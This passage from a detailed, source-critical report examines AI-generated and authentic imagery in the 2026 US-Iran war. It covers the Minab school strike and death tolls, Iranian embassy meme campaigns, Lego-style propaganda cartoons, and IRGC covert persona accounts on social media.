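The base in the fake picture also suffered real damage. A video from 28 February shows an apparent drone hitting a radome, the protective dome over an antenna. Beaule and colleagues, writing for ABC News, describe the losses there as radar equipment. The Space Review identifies destroyed satellite-communications terminals at the base, so the dome in the picture may not have covered a radar.

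The evidence of damage to radars elsewhere is strong. By 18 March, ABC News had counted at least ten radar sites struck by Iran or its allies. A Jordanian source confirmed that a strike had damaged a missile-defence radar in Jordan, and Kuwait confirmed damage to radar domes at Camp Arifjan, the US Army's regional headquarters.

A larger *Washington Post* investigation, however, found no manipulated images among 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated outlets had published as evidence of strikes on American bases. Reporters compared each image with lower-resolution pictures from the European Union's Copernicus satellites and, where possible, with Planet's. They verified 109 and could not reach a conclusion on the other 19, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). Including 10 damaged structures that the reporters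 found themselves, the investigation counted damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

Iran chose which images to release, so even authentic ones reveal little about how many missiles missed. The US military also disputed that the damage was extensive, without giving details. Still, the Iranian images became valuable evidence. The Jerusalem Post reports that the *New York Times* also relied on them when it investigated new strikes in the summer, checking them against video from the ground and blurred NASA and European imagery.

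The fake therefore looks like a blunder even from Iran's point of view. Iran had real damage to show, and a well-known forgery gives Iran's opponents a reason to distrust the genuine pictures. Real evidence is easier to dismiss when people know that fakes are common, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In mid-March Trump accused Iran of spreading fabricated images and dismissed reports of damage to American aircraft and naval vessels, according to Iran International's *Trump accuses Iran of AI-driven disinformation, dismisses battlefield claims* (2026). Some of the images were fake, including those of the burning *Abraham Lincoln*. But the accusation could also make readers doubt reports of real losses, such as the command aircraft that Iran destroyed in Saudi Arabia later that month.

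### NewsGuard's counts of false claims

The radar picture was one of many false claims in Iranian media that week. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news outlets, found five false claims from Iranian sources in the two weeks before the war, and 18 related to the war between 28 February and about 6 March. The second period was about half as long, so the daily rate rose roughly sevenfold.

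NewsGuard's analysts look for claims that are spreading, test them and publish an explanation of why each is false. For one supposed strike on the *Abraham Lincoln*, they found that the video had been online since June 2025 and the photograph since 2013, and they cited a denial by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. NewsGuard counts distinct claims, regardless of how many people saw each one. A war also gives state media far more to make claims about, and probably leads analysts to search harder. The rise is too steep to dismiss, but it doesn't precisely measure how much more dishonest Iranian outlets became.

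Denials by a military at war also need checking. Lahiri describes an IRGC claim that 650 American troops were killed or wounded in the first two days. Central Command answered that six had died, which did not refute the claim because it left out the wounded. The US military later reported more than 400 injured by late April, so the IRGC's figure for the first two days still looks far too high.

By 13 November, NewsGuard had identified 169 false claims about the war from all sources, most of them favourable to Iran (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*). Only "a handful" of them originated with Iranian state media. NewsGuard suggests that American and Israeli bombing, which hit the state broadcaster's headquarters, may have limited state media's output. It also notes that Iran has generally produced far less disinformation than Russia or China.

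The small number is consistent with the 18 claims of the first week, because an outlet can publish a falsehood that it did not originate. NewsGuard found that many of the doctored images in Iranian media came from outside the country. If the Austrian account did post the radar picture first, the *Tehran Times*, a state-affiliated newspaper, endorsed a fake that it did not create.

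## Fabricated pictures of the Minab school strike

On 28 February, a missile strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Like the *Tehran Times*, Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated a real attack with a fabricated picture, in this case an AI-generated image of a child's bloodied backpack. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister shared a genuine photograph of graves for the victims, and critics dismissed it as fake.

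### Who struck the school

The school stood next to an IRGC naval compound, and a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. There is strong evidence that American forces hit the school, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

Some of the best early evidence came from Mehr, an Iranian news agency, which released footage of a missile striking the area beside the school. The investigative group Bellingcat and the BBC's verification team worked out where the camera had been and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the *New York Times* reported on 11 March that an American military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and that the targeting data was out of date.

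Four days before that report, Trump had said that the strike was "done by Iran" and called Iran's munitions very inaccurate. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). That standard is lower than the proof a criminal court would need. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. In its view, the United States failed to update its targeting database or confirm that the building was a military objective, and acted recklessly.

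The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission also concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". This rules out a stray missile, but it does not mean that anyone knowingly aimed at children, because someone could have chosen the building from an old file. The mission's report, which also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, drew on 73 interviews, satellite images and video. Neither government cooperated fully.

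The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for their release. In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. On 9 November, after the elections, a Republican congressman cited the strike in an impeachment resolution against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing.

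### The death toll

Published figures for the dead differ, and nearly all of them come from Iranian officials.

- 28 February: at least 108, according to a Red Crescent spokesperson whom New Lines Magazine cites. The figure reached 153 the next day.
- 3 March: at least 165, the number given in a fact-checking segment carried by Guardian Nigeria on the day of the mass funeral.
- Early March: 168, from Iranian authorities. The Korea Times was still attributing this figure to Iranian state media in September.
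- 23 March: more than 170, which Tuquero attributes to officials.
- 9 April: 156, announced by Minab's prosecutor as the final toll. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child.
- 17 September: more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren, the Iranian officials' figures that Geo News gives in its account of the UN findings.

Bloomberg reported in September that at least 123 children had died, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The prosecutor's count of 120 may leave out three pupils whose remains searchers never found.

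The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and probably the best available, although it came from an official of a government at war. Identification was slow, and as late as July officials said that DNA tests had matched 62 body fragments to 32 pupils. The higher figure of 168 nevertheless remained a symbol, and Iran's footballers wore it on pins before the World Cup in June.

Early reports also misdescribed the victims. Boys and girls studied at the school on separate floors, and the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were 73 boys and 47 girls. But journalists and officials called it a girls' school, and on 4 March the UN mission said that most of the dead appeared to be schoolgirls, according to The Kathmandu Post (2026). These discrepancies do not cast doubt on the strike itself, since every count made after the rescue work ended was well over a hundred dead.

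### The backpack and other fakes

The embassy's post of 28 February was an act of the Iranian state, but nobody has shown who made the picture or whether embassy staff knew it was artificial when they posted it. They may have copied it from a sympathiser.

Tuquero reports that the picture was AI-generated but does not explain how anyone established this. This makes the judgement harder to check than the one about the satellite picture of the Qatari radar, for which analysts found the original photograph. A close-up of a bag is also harder to verify because it shows no street or building to compare with a map.

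Iran didn't need to invent such a picture, because genuine footage from Minab shows rescuers recovering school bags and a man holding up dusty textbooks he had pulled from the rubble. A New Lines Magazine article mentions a bloodstained backpack among the images that circulated after the strike, but doesn't make clear whether this was a real bag or the one in the embassy's picture.

Fact-checkers have explained their reasoning more fully for other Minab fakes. Zarah Sultana, a British MP, shared a picture that supposedly showed the children's burial. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, compared it with pictures of the graves released by Iranian state media and found that they did not match. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, analysed the picture and concluded that AI had generated it. Full Fact also looked for the earliest copy online, and the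 account that had posted it acknowledged sharing an AI-generated picture, apparently as a symbol.

An openly symbolic picture can therefore become false evidence when other people share it without the explanation. If the burial picture were part of an influence operation, a politician's endorsement would put it in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, but Full Fact's account does not connect it to the Iranian state.

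The Pakistani newspaper Dawn examined a viral picture of the funeral, possibly the same one. The framed photographs beside two of the bodies were identical, and a mourner's hand blurred into the fabric it touched. One detection tool gave a 97% probability that the picture was AI-generated, and another gave a 3% probability that it was real. The identical photographs are better evidence than either percentage because anyone can check them in the picture.

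The fakes continued after the first weeks. In March, photographers recorded Iran's national football team holding up school bags in memory of the victims before a match. An AI-generated picture of a player with a pink backpack later spread as a record of an on-pitch tribute. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that the picture contained Google's SynthID watermark, which showed that someone had made it with OpenAI's tools.

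### The photograph of the graves

Around the time of the funeral, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi shared an aerial photograph of excavators digging at least a hundred graves, marked out in rows of white chalk rectangles. Some viewers found it so strange that they called it AI-generated, and AI chatbots added to the confusion by attributing it to other disasters. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), information-warfare analyst Tal Hagin warns against relying on a chatbot's summary, because the answer depends on the chatbot's data and the wording of the question.

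The photograph was real, and fact-checkers confirmed that it showed the Hermud cemetery in Minab. Investigators normally locate an aerial photograph by matching fixed features, such as roads, walls and older graves, with satellite images of the same place. A match makes it very unlikely that a generator invented the whole scene. It does not on its own prove that new graves are there, since a forger can alter a genuine photograph, as happened with the Bahrain naval base. In Minab, however, thousands of people attended the funeral on 3 March, and other pictures show mourners lowering shrouded bodies into the graves.

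The reaction to the graves is an example of the liar's dividend. When fakes such as the backpack are common, people can dismiss a genuine picture by saying that it looks artificial, without explaining where it came from. To rebut them, a journalist has to find the cemetery. Mahsa Alimardani told Tuquero that this is a "low-effort, high-impact way to discredit real documentation".

The accusation can work without fully convincing anyone, because an undecided reader may stop trusting pictures from Minab. A viewer may make it sincerely because the chalk rectangles look suspicious to him, but his mistake still helps anyone who would prefer the deaths to be forgotten.

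Iran's supporters have also dismissed authentic material as fake. On 15 March, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video joking about rumours that he was dead. Some accounts claimed the video was AI-generated and took it as confirmation that he had died. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, and other recordings of the event exist. Marchl and colleagues report that false claims about the war increasingly present authentic material as artificial.

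### What people denying the strike cited

Alimardani wrote to Tuquero that the regime "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery" in Minab, and that the exposure of those fakes now helps people who deny that the bombing happened. Her argument is plausible and fits the reaction to the graves, but most of the documented denials did not rely on the exposed fakes.

Several posts about the strike made false claims that did not need AI. One viral post said that a genuine video of the ruined school showed an attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, where the Taliban attacked a school in 2014. DW disproved the claim. Others blamed a failed Iranian missile and offered photographs from Zanjan, a city in a different part of the country. A post on 1 March said that Iran had confessed to bombing the school by mistake. The next day, Ramirez Uribe (2026) found in *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly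 strike on girls’ school* that there had been no confession. The claims about a stray missile and a confession are about who hit the school, not whether it was hit, so a fake backpack would have done little to support them.

HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel bias in the media, made a more careful case for doubt. Within days of the strike, it argued that news outlets had repeated Iranian state media's death toll without asking why there were no independent photographs of casualties, hospitals or funerals. It said it was not asserting what had or had not happened. Its point about sources was reasonable because Iran does restrict reporters, but its description of the evidence was wrong or soon became so. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, Reuters and Factnameh verified videos of the destroyed school, and the funeral took place three days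 after the strike.

HonestReporting's earlier article stressed that the school adjoined an IRGC base and cited reports that the missiles were aimed at the base. It was right about the location, but the UN mission later rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident. Neither argument relied on a picture exposed as fake, and HonestReporting's complaint was that there were too few pictures.

Iran's own internet shutdown partly caused that shortage, and much of what did get out came through state outlets that foreigners had good reason to distrust. In the first week, both problems probably helped doubters more than the backpack did.

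Timing may explain part of the mismatch. Alimardani made her argument on 19 March, nearly three weeks after the strike, while most of the denials described here date from the first days after it, when fact-checkers had exposed few of the fakes. The evidence supports a narrower version of her claim, that fakes made it easier to reject a real photograph of the graves. Nobody has shown that the embassy's picture in particular caused people to deny the deaths.

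### Trump's accusations of 15 March

President Trump also accused Iran of faking events, some of which had really happened. On 15 March, in a Truth Social post and to reporters on Air Force One, he called AI a "disinformation weapon" that Iran was using to exaggerate its successes and popular support. He also said, without giving evidence, that Western media were working in "close coordination" with Iran. Cai (2026) checked his three examples for Reuters in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*.

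Trump was mostly right about the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*. Iran's claim to have hit it was false. Tuquero explains that PolitiFact compared the best-known video with photographs of the carrier from 2019 and January 2026 and found the video's runway lines in the wrong places. But some of the other false pictures were simply old, and it is still unknown who made the AI-generated video. Trump also said publications that spread the story should face treason charges. According to Cai, few Western outlets had picked it up.

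Trump wrongly said that Iran had shown "kamikaze boats" that do not exist. Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which Iranian boats loaded with explosives appeared to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died. Trump did not say which images he meant, so he may have seen a fake picture of other boats.

The last example was a rally of 250,000 people in support of Mojtaba Khamenei, the new Supreme Leader. Trump said that the pictures were "totally AI generated" and that the rally "never took place". Cai searched briefly and found no Western report with that number, so the figure is unverified. But several pro-government demonstrations had taken place since the war began, and Reuters and other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after Khamenei's appointment.

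An account on X had already accused the *New York Times* of publishing an AI-generated picture of one such crowd. A photojournalist had taken the picture, and three days before Trump spoke, Tuquero reported that it was authentic. It shows that people attended, but not how popular the new leader was, since a government can organise attendance.

Iran's claim about the carrier was a conspicuous lie about its military success, so people who knew this could reasonably suspect that the boats and the crowds were fake too. Both were inconvenient for Trump, who wanted to present Iran as beaten and its government as unpopular. He stood to gain from the confusion, but it is unclear whether he knew that the boats and the crowds were real, so the episode does not prove that he lied.

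Hegseth brought up the carrier again at a press briefing on 19 March, saying that Iran's leaders "make up fake reports and fake images to lie to their own people", according to Tuquero. Hegseth treated the images as Iran's own work, which went beyond the public evidence.

On 14 March, the day before Trump's remarks, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had threatened broadcasters over their coverage of the war, saying that stations that did not "correct course" could lose their licences. The FCC licenses individual television and radio stations, but not newspapers or websites. Trump had just criticised the coverage himself, and had previously called for broadcasters he considered unfair to lose their licences.

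Such a threat could discourage stations from showing genuine pictures as well as fakes. A station that broadcast the Basra footage or the crowds in Tehran would have been reporting accurately, but the president was calling such pictures Iranian inventions. Emerson Brooking told Tuquero that the White House seemed set on "linking any setback in the war effort to Iranian disinformation". He added that the government had left itself unable to see the actual threat by closing the offices that used to track it.

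## AI cartoons mocking Trump and the embassy accounts that shared them

Iran also attacked Trump with AI-generated cartoons that no viewer would mistake for real footage. State television, a small Tehran studio called Explosive Media and Iranian embassies circulated videos in which he appeared as a plastic toy, a pirate and a singer of 1980s pop. These reached far more people than the fake radar picture, and the most popular one shared by an embassy had 24.1 million views.

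### The Lego-style films

A state-run institute, Revayat-e Fath, made the first Lego-style film of the war, and state television broadcast it. The film lasts just over two minutes and has no dialogue, so people in any country can follow it. Adnkronos' *Iran, Tehran’s ‘Lego’ propaganda, video shows Trump and Netanyahu with the devil* (2026) describes the plot. A toy Trump weeps over the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Netanyahu consoles him, with the devil beside them. Trump then presses a red button to start the war, and a missile hits a classroom full of girls. An Iranian officer finds a backpack in the rubble and bursts into tears. Iranian forces then take revenge on American and Israeli targets.

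The film depicts Trump going to war to escape a scandal and the children of Minab dying as a result. In the last scene an American aircraft carrier burns, according to The Daily Beast's *Iran Trolls President Donald Trump’s Jeffrey Epstein Files Woes in Lego Propaganda*. The scene resembles Iran's false claim about the *Abraham Lincoln*, but a cartoon doesn't require photographic evidence. State media had released a similar film, with the same three villains, after the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

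Explosive Media's films are faster and funnier, with rap lyrics in English. In one, Trump sweats over a ceasefire request that Iran ignores. He holds up a sign reading "VICTORY!", but the camera then moves to show his trousers on fire and the sign reading "I am a loser". The joke depends on the English playground rhyme "liar, liar, pants on fire". Another film shows George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, under a policeman's boot. In the lyrics, Iran is "standing here for everyone your system ever wronged".

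McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*, that pro-Iranian cartoons have shown the bruise on Trump's right hand, quarrels within his political movement and Hegseth's confirmation hearing. Few people outside the United States would recognise all of these, which suggests that the cartoons were made for Americans.

### The "Toy Story" clip and its antisemitic motif

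On 14 April, Iran's embassy in the Netherlands posted a clip based on Pixar's film *Toy Story*. In it, Netanyahu is a boy playing with a doll that looks like Trump. He tells the doll, "You are my favorite toy. You do everything I say." The embassy's caption, which Hidabroot reproduces, announced a "New MAGA Toy Story" and joked that "America First" looked more like Israel first.

The clip targeted a division among Trump's supporters, some of whom thought he was fighting Israel's war. A *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, called the clip a modern version of an antisemitic trope, the old accusation that Jews secretly control governments. The clip goes beyond the reasonable debate over how far Israel influenced Trump's decision to attack by portraying an American president as having no will of his own and a Jewish leader as his owner.

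Explosive Media has used a cruder image, of Netanyahu drinking blood. When the BBC asked about antisemitism, the studio's representative said that its videos were "anti-Zionist" and that the blood represented atrocities Netanyahu had committed. This defence is weak because the accusation that Jews consume their victims' blood is centuries older than Zionism, and the studio could have depicted a war crime in many other ways.

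In March, the same embassy had posted a video about the Minab school, a version of Pixar's *Inside Out* in which demons inside Trump's head tell him to lie to the press. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) compares it to a Second World War poster that showed skeletons and snakes inside Hitler's brain. In a post on the same day as the video, the embassy mourned "168 innocent schoolchildren", although that figure included adults.

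### What ties the makers to the state

The Iranian state produced the Revayat-e Fath film, since a state institute made it. Its connection to Explosive Media is harder to establish.

The studio says it has fewer than ten members. It told McNeil that they were "a group of friends working voluntarily" who received no funding and paid for their own internet. Its representative, who calls himself Mr Explosive, appeared only in silhouette in his BBC interview. He first denied working for the government, but then admitted that it was a "customer". In earlier messages, he had told the BBC that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects.

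The admission is good evidence that the government paid the studio, because it contradicted what the studio had been telling journalists and did not help its image. But he did not say which projects the government paid for, so the money may have been for the Lego-style films or for other work.

Explosive Media also has a personal link to a senior official. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, the Canadian government's unit for monitoring foreign influence operations, follows one of the presenters in the studio's Persian-language videos.

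1. The man has appeared in more than twenty videos since the studio opened its Telegram channel in June 2025.
2. An Instagram post of 17 March 2026 lists as a collaborator on a Lego-style film someone who strongly resembles him. Instagram requires a collaborator to approve such a listing.
3. In 2024 that collaborator worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, who was running for president. Jalili represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council.
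4. In June 2025 the collaborator appeared on Jalili's own Telegram account and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media.

RRM Canada says in its summary that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, but its detailed assessment is only that Explosive Media is "likely linked" to Jalili. The more cautious wording is better, because the second step relies partly on a resemblance and a former campaign worker could start a studio without Jalili's orders. Still, Jalili's account promoted the studio months before it became famous, so his circle evidently approved of it.

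Mahsa Alimardani told McNeil that anyone in Iran with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". Mr Explosive confirmed part of this when he said he was using "journalist internet" granted by the government. Irish broadcaster RTÉ adds that the authorities would have closed the studio by now if they disliked it. Both arguments show that the government permits the studio's work, but not that it controls the studio. They are consistent with Recorded Future's judgement that the government very likely co-opts or contracts with such groups.

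Other makers have no known tie to the state. Iran's embassy in South Africa shared a German content creator's video of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of the French hit "Voyage, voyage".

Mahdi Hemmat, an Iranian-American who also makes Lego-style rap videos, worked as a neonatal nurse in Milwaukee, according to mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026). Torre News' *Iran winning information war* (2026) shows that the Russian state broadcaster RT interviewed him in April. The interview brought him publicity, but it is not evidence that Russia or Iran paid for his work. Alimardani's argument about internet access does not apply to him if he was working from America.

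### How the films reached Western users

Explosive Media's first videos were one minute long, in Persian, and had human presenters, and few people watched them. On 7 March it switched to English and Lego-style figures. RRM Canada found that RT and an Iranian state radio account posted the first of the new films on X within 12 hours. According to To Vima, embassies and an IRGC-affiliated news site helped spread the studio's work. Some of the IRGC's covert personas also reposted the cartoons.

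Western users then did much of the distribution. The British channel GB News posted one of the films on TikTok with a caption crediting Iranian state television. RRM Canada attributes the film to Explosive Media, so the caption was probably wrong, unless state television had also broadcast it. Stories about the studio in the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* brought it more viewers.

RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users watched the films in March, but elsewhere it describes the same 83 million as views, and one person can account for many views. It also gives a higher estimate of 200 million users to allow for copies that platforms had removed, but it doesn't show how it arrived at this number.

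Only about 4 million of the 83 million views came from accounts located in Iran or Russia. RRM Canada concludes that state media helped the films spread early on but mattered little afterwards. That is plausible, but its breakdown by platform covers only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Iranian and Russian state media also regularly shared the films with millions of followers on X, so their role may have been larger than RRM Canada concludes.

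The films spread across several platforms and far beyond the communities where they started, which puts them in at least Category Three of the Breakout Scale. Journalists reported on them as propaganda, so the news coverage does not move them to Category Four.

### The embassies and the thirtyfold rise in likes

Before the war, Iran's embassies mostly posted about trade delegations and similar business. By April they were mocking Trump and adding to each other's jokes. After Trump demanded, with expletives, that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa said the key was under the flowerpot, and the embassy in Bulgaria added that "Epstein's friends need keys". When Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation at 8 p.m., the embassy in Zimbabwe asked whether he could do it in the early afternoon instead.

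*Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) measured the response for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. It compared about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian diplomats, embassies and government officials during the first 50 days of the war, 28 February to 18 April, with the same accounts over the previous 50 days. The sample excluded the accounts of Ali Khamenei, who died on the first day of the war.

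| | 50 days before | First 50 days of war | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | about 4 times |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | about 33 times |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | about 16 times |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | about 5 times |

The widely quoted thirtyfold rise in "engagement" is therefore a rise in likes, and part of it came from the accounts posting more. Likes per post rose roughly ninefold, from about 63 to 550.

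Sikora and Bodnar also report that shares rose from 4.3 million to 76 million. The 76 million figure is hard to believe because it is more than three times the number of likes, and the most-shared post had only 46,000 shares. Nearly half of the embassies' posts were reposts, so the software may have counted shares of other people's posts as theirs.

A second study, ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026), found an even steeper rise. It followed 98 embassy and consulate accounts from 28 February to 10 May and compared them with the previous 72 days. Engagement, which here included comments, reposts and clicks as well as likes, was about 80 times higher, and the accounts had 597 million views. ASL19, a group that works for internet freedom in Iran, excluded politicians such as Foreign Minister Araghchi. They probably had more followers before the war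 than the average consulate, so leaving them out would lower the baseline and make the increase look larger.

Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone can't explain these gains. The jokes probably helped. The embassy in South Africa went from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000, which is hard to imagine with routine diplomatic posts. But Sikora and Bodnar did not compare the joking embassies with Iranian embassies that stayed formal, or with the embassies of other countries at war. ASL19 found that the largest peaks came in early April, when Trump was threatening Iran's infrastructure, so news of the war also drew people in.

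How much AI contributed is also unclear. The most-viewed post was a video made with AI, in which Jesus knocks Trump into a pit of fire. The embassy in Tajikistan posted it in response to a picture Trump had published that appeared to show him as Jesus. But "We've lost the keys" had 6.9 million views and did not use AI.

Nobody outside the Iranian government seems to know who directs the embassies' jokes. ASL19 could tell that the accounts were coordinating, but not whether Iranian diplomats wrote all the posts themselves or employed local media teams.

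### Why satire escapes fact-checkers and deepfake rules

Most of the cartoons contain nothing for a fact-checker to correct. One that shows Netanyahu holding a Trump doll expresses an opinion about their relationship, and there is no original photograph to compare it with. Jessica Brandt, who used to lead the American intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, says "you can't fact-check a joke". Her article *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* explains that most existing defences have the same weakness. Detection tools, AI labels and watermarks are meant for people who might be deceived, but viewers learn nothing new from a label saying that AI made a Lego figure.

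Governments also fight influence operations by exposing who is behind them. This is useless against an embassy that posts under its own name. (Open attribution does allow an older remedy. In April, Britain summoned Iran's ambassador over a post on the London embassy's Telegram channel, which called on Iranians in Britain to join a campaign of support for the regime. The Foreign Office said that such messages could be read as encouraging violence.)

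Exposure is more useful against Explosive Media, which hid that the government was a customer, because a label disclosing that relationship would give viewers information the cartoons don't.

Cartoons can also make factual claims. One of Explosive Media's films shows Iranian soldiers capturing an American pilot after shooting down his aircraft. American officials say that special forces rescued him on 4 April. Mr Explosive told the BBC that there may have been no lost pilot and that the Americans had really come to steal uranium. An American TikTok influencer then told her viewers that the Lego-style videos had been "shockingly accurate" and had broken the story. Fact-checkers can examine the pilot story like any other, but few people expect news in a cartoon, and its makers can always say it was a joke.

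### Whether the cartoons persuade anyone

Several analysts think the cartoons can change minds, or at least reach people older Iranian propaganda could not. Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, says in To Vima that the makers took up conversations "already happening on both the left and right". An American who distrusts Trump over the Epstein files can enjoy a film about them without admiring the Islamic Republic. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher, told the BBC that AI models trained largely on Western data help foreign governments produce culturally suitable material, which they used to find difficult. DFRLab, cited by RRM Canada, credits humour with attracting "politically uninvested people" who would otherwise have ignored the war.

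Sikora and Bodnar make the strongest claim, that the jokes have helped internet users forget or ignore Iran's human rights abuses and have recast the country as a witty underdog. Their data don't show this, because a like on "We've lost the keys" may mean that someone now thinks better of Iran, dislikes Trump, or found the line funny.

There is also good reason to think that many viewers already agreed with the cartoons. Darren Linvill told the *New York Times* that the Iranians were "winning the propaganda war" (Myers, Hsu and Thompson, *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*). But he also told York (2026) of France 24 that the cartoons were spreading among communities "critical of the war and hungry for this messaging". York also cites an Ipsos poll from mid-March in which 58% of Americans opposed the strikes. That was only about a week after Explosive Media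 switched to English and weeks before the embassies' most popular jokes, so the cartoons had apparently done little to create that majority.

Others may have had no political reaction. An analysis on RTÉ's website describes people with little interest in the politics sharing the embassies' posts because they found them funny. DFRLab thinks the humour can win these people over, but they are also the most likely to laugh and then forget the posts.

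None of these analysts compared the opinions of people who watched the cartoons with those of similar people who did not. They did establish that Iran drew a great deal of attention, which it had rarely managed before. The cartoons probably did more to give opponents of the war something to share than to change anyone's mind.

### What the platforms did about the makers

YouTube closed Explosive Media's channel on 27 March. A spokesman said the channel had broken the rules on "spam, deceptive practices and scams", but did not elaborate (The Star, *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump*, 2026). The studio said YouTube had removed the channel "again" for "violent content", and asked whether Lego-style animations were really violent (Combs, *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*, 2026).

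YouTube's rule covers misleading thumbnails, comment spam, unauthorised use of other people's material and financial scams, among other things. The National (2026) could not establish which applied. Iran's foreign ministry accused the company of trying to "suppress the truth". YouTube's explanation was too vague for anyone to judge that accusation, and its treatment of Iranian channels looks inconsistent. Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Profits Off U.S.-Sanctioned Iranians Amid Middle East Conflict* identified more than 50 channels belonging to Iranian entities under American sanctions.

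The ban did little to limit the films' spread because other people kept posting them, according to an AFP report carried by Channels Television. Instagram reportedly removed one of the studio's accounts too, but another under its name was still active in mid-April. The studio also remained on X and Telegram.

X acted against Explosive Media in July, after the studio's videos had become threatening. Senator Lindsey Graham had just died, and the studio published a film in which a cloaked figure frightens him into a heart attack. A medic then ticks "Lindsey" off a list, and the next name is "Laura". The activist Laura Loomer took this as a death threat. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*, the studio said that X removed the film after 1.9 million views and locked the studio's account. The Telegram post of the film, captioned "Who's next?",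 stayed up.

Later that month X suspended the accounts of Tasnim, the IRGC-controlled news agency. *איפה להרוג את מלניה* (שפיץ, 2026) reports that Tasnim had published an AI-generated video called "Where to Kill Melania", which presented possible ways to attack Trump's wife. A platform can apply a rule against threats to a cartoon without deciding whether the cartoon is deceptive.

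## The Revolutionary Guard's accounts posing as Texans, Scots and Irish

While Iran's embassies mocked Trump openly, covert accounts that researchers tie to the IRGC posed as invented people, such as a Scottish woman who wanted independence or a Latina in Texas who was angry about immigration raids. On 11 March 2026, *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) exposed a network of these accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X. Murray and Linvill work at Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, which had exposed a larger group of accounts posing as Scots in 2024.

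### The size of the network

Published counts of the accounts differ by one. Murray and Linvill give "at least 62" in their abstract, while the Jerusalem Post gives at least 61, the sum of 47 accounts on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. Both figures appear in the Fox News article *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* (Kornick, 2026). The breakdown may omit one account, but the difference hardly matters because both figures are minimums. The widely quoted total of 59,403 original posts covers only the 47 accounts on X, an average of about 1,260 posts each.

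The 13 Spanish-language accounts, all on X, claimed to belong to progressive Latinas in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Those claiming to be in Venezuela and Chile also supported Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The other 34 accounts on X, and all those on Instagram and Bluesky, posed as people from Britain and Ireland. They attacked Britain's Labour government and the royal family. The "Scots" and the "English" supported Scottish independence, and the "Irish" wanted a united Ireland.

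According to Kornick, most of the accounts were less than a year old, and the oldest dated from December 2023. So press reports of operators who spent years building a following can be true of only a few accounts.

### The life of a persona

The best-documented personas are four young people from Belfast called Eoin O'Reilly, Conor Byrne, Fiona Doyle and Niamh McDonagh. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026), written for ISD, analyses their X posts from August 2024 to 4 February 2026. O'Connor looked at the accounts again in March. OpenAI and the Clemson researchers examined the same accounts. The four behaved so similarly that they can be described together.

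1. The operators created all four accounts on 16 August 2024. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had disrupted an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. The accounts may have been a fresh start after that, but the date could be a coincidence.
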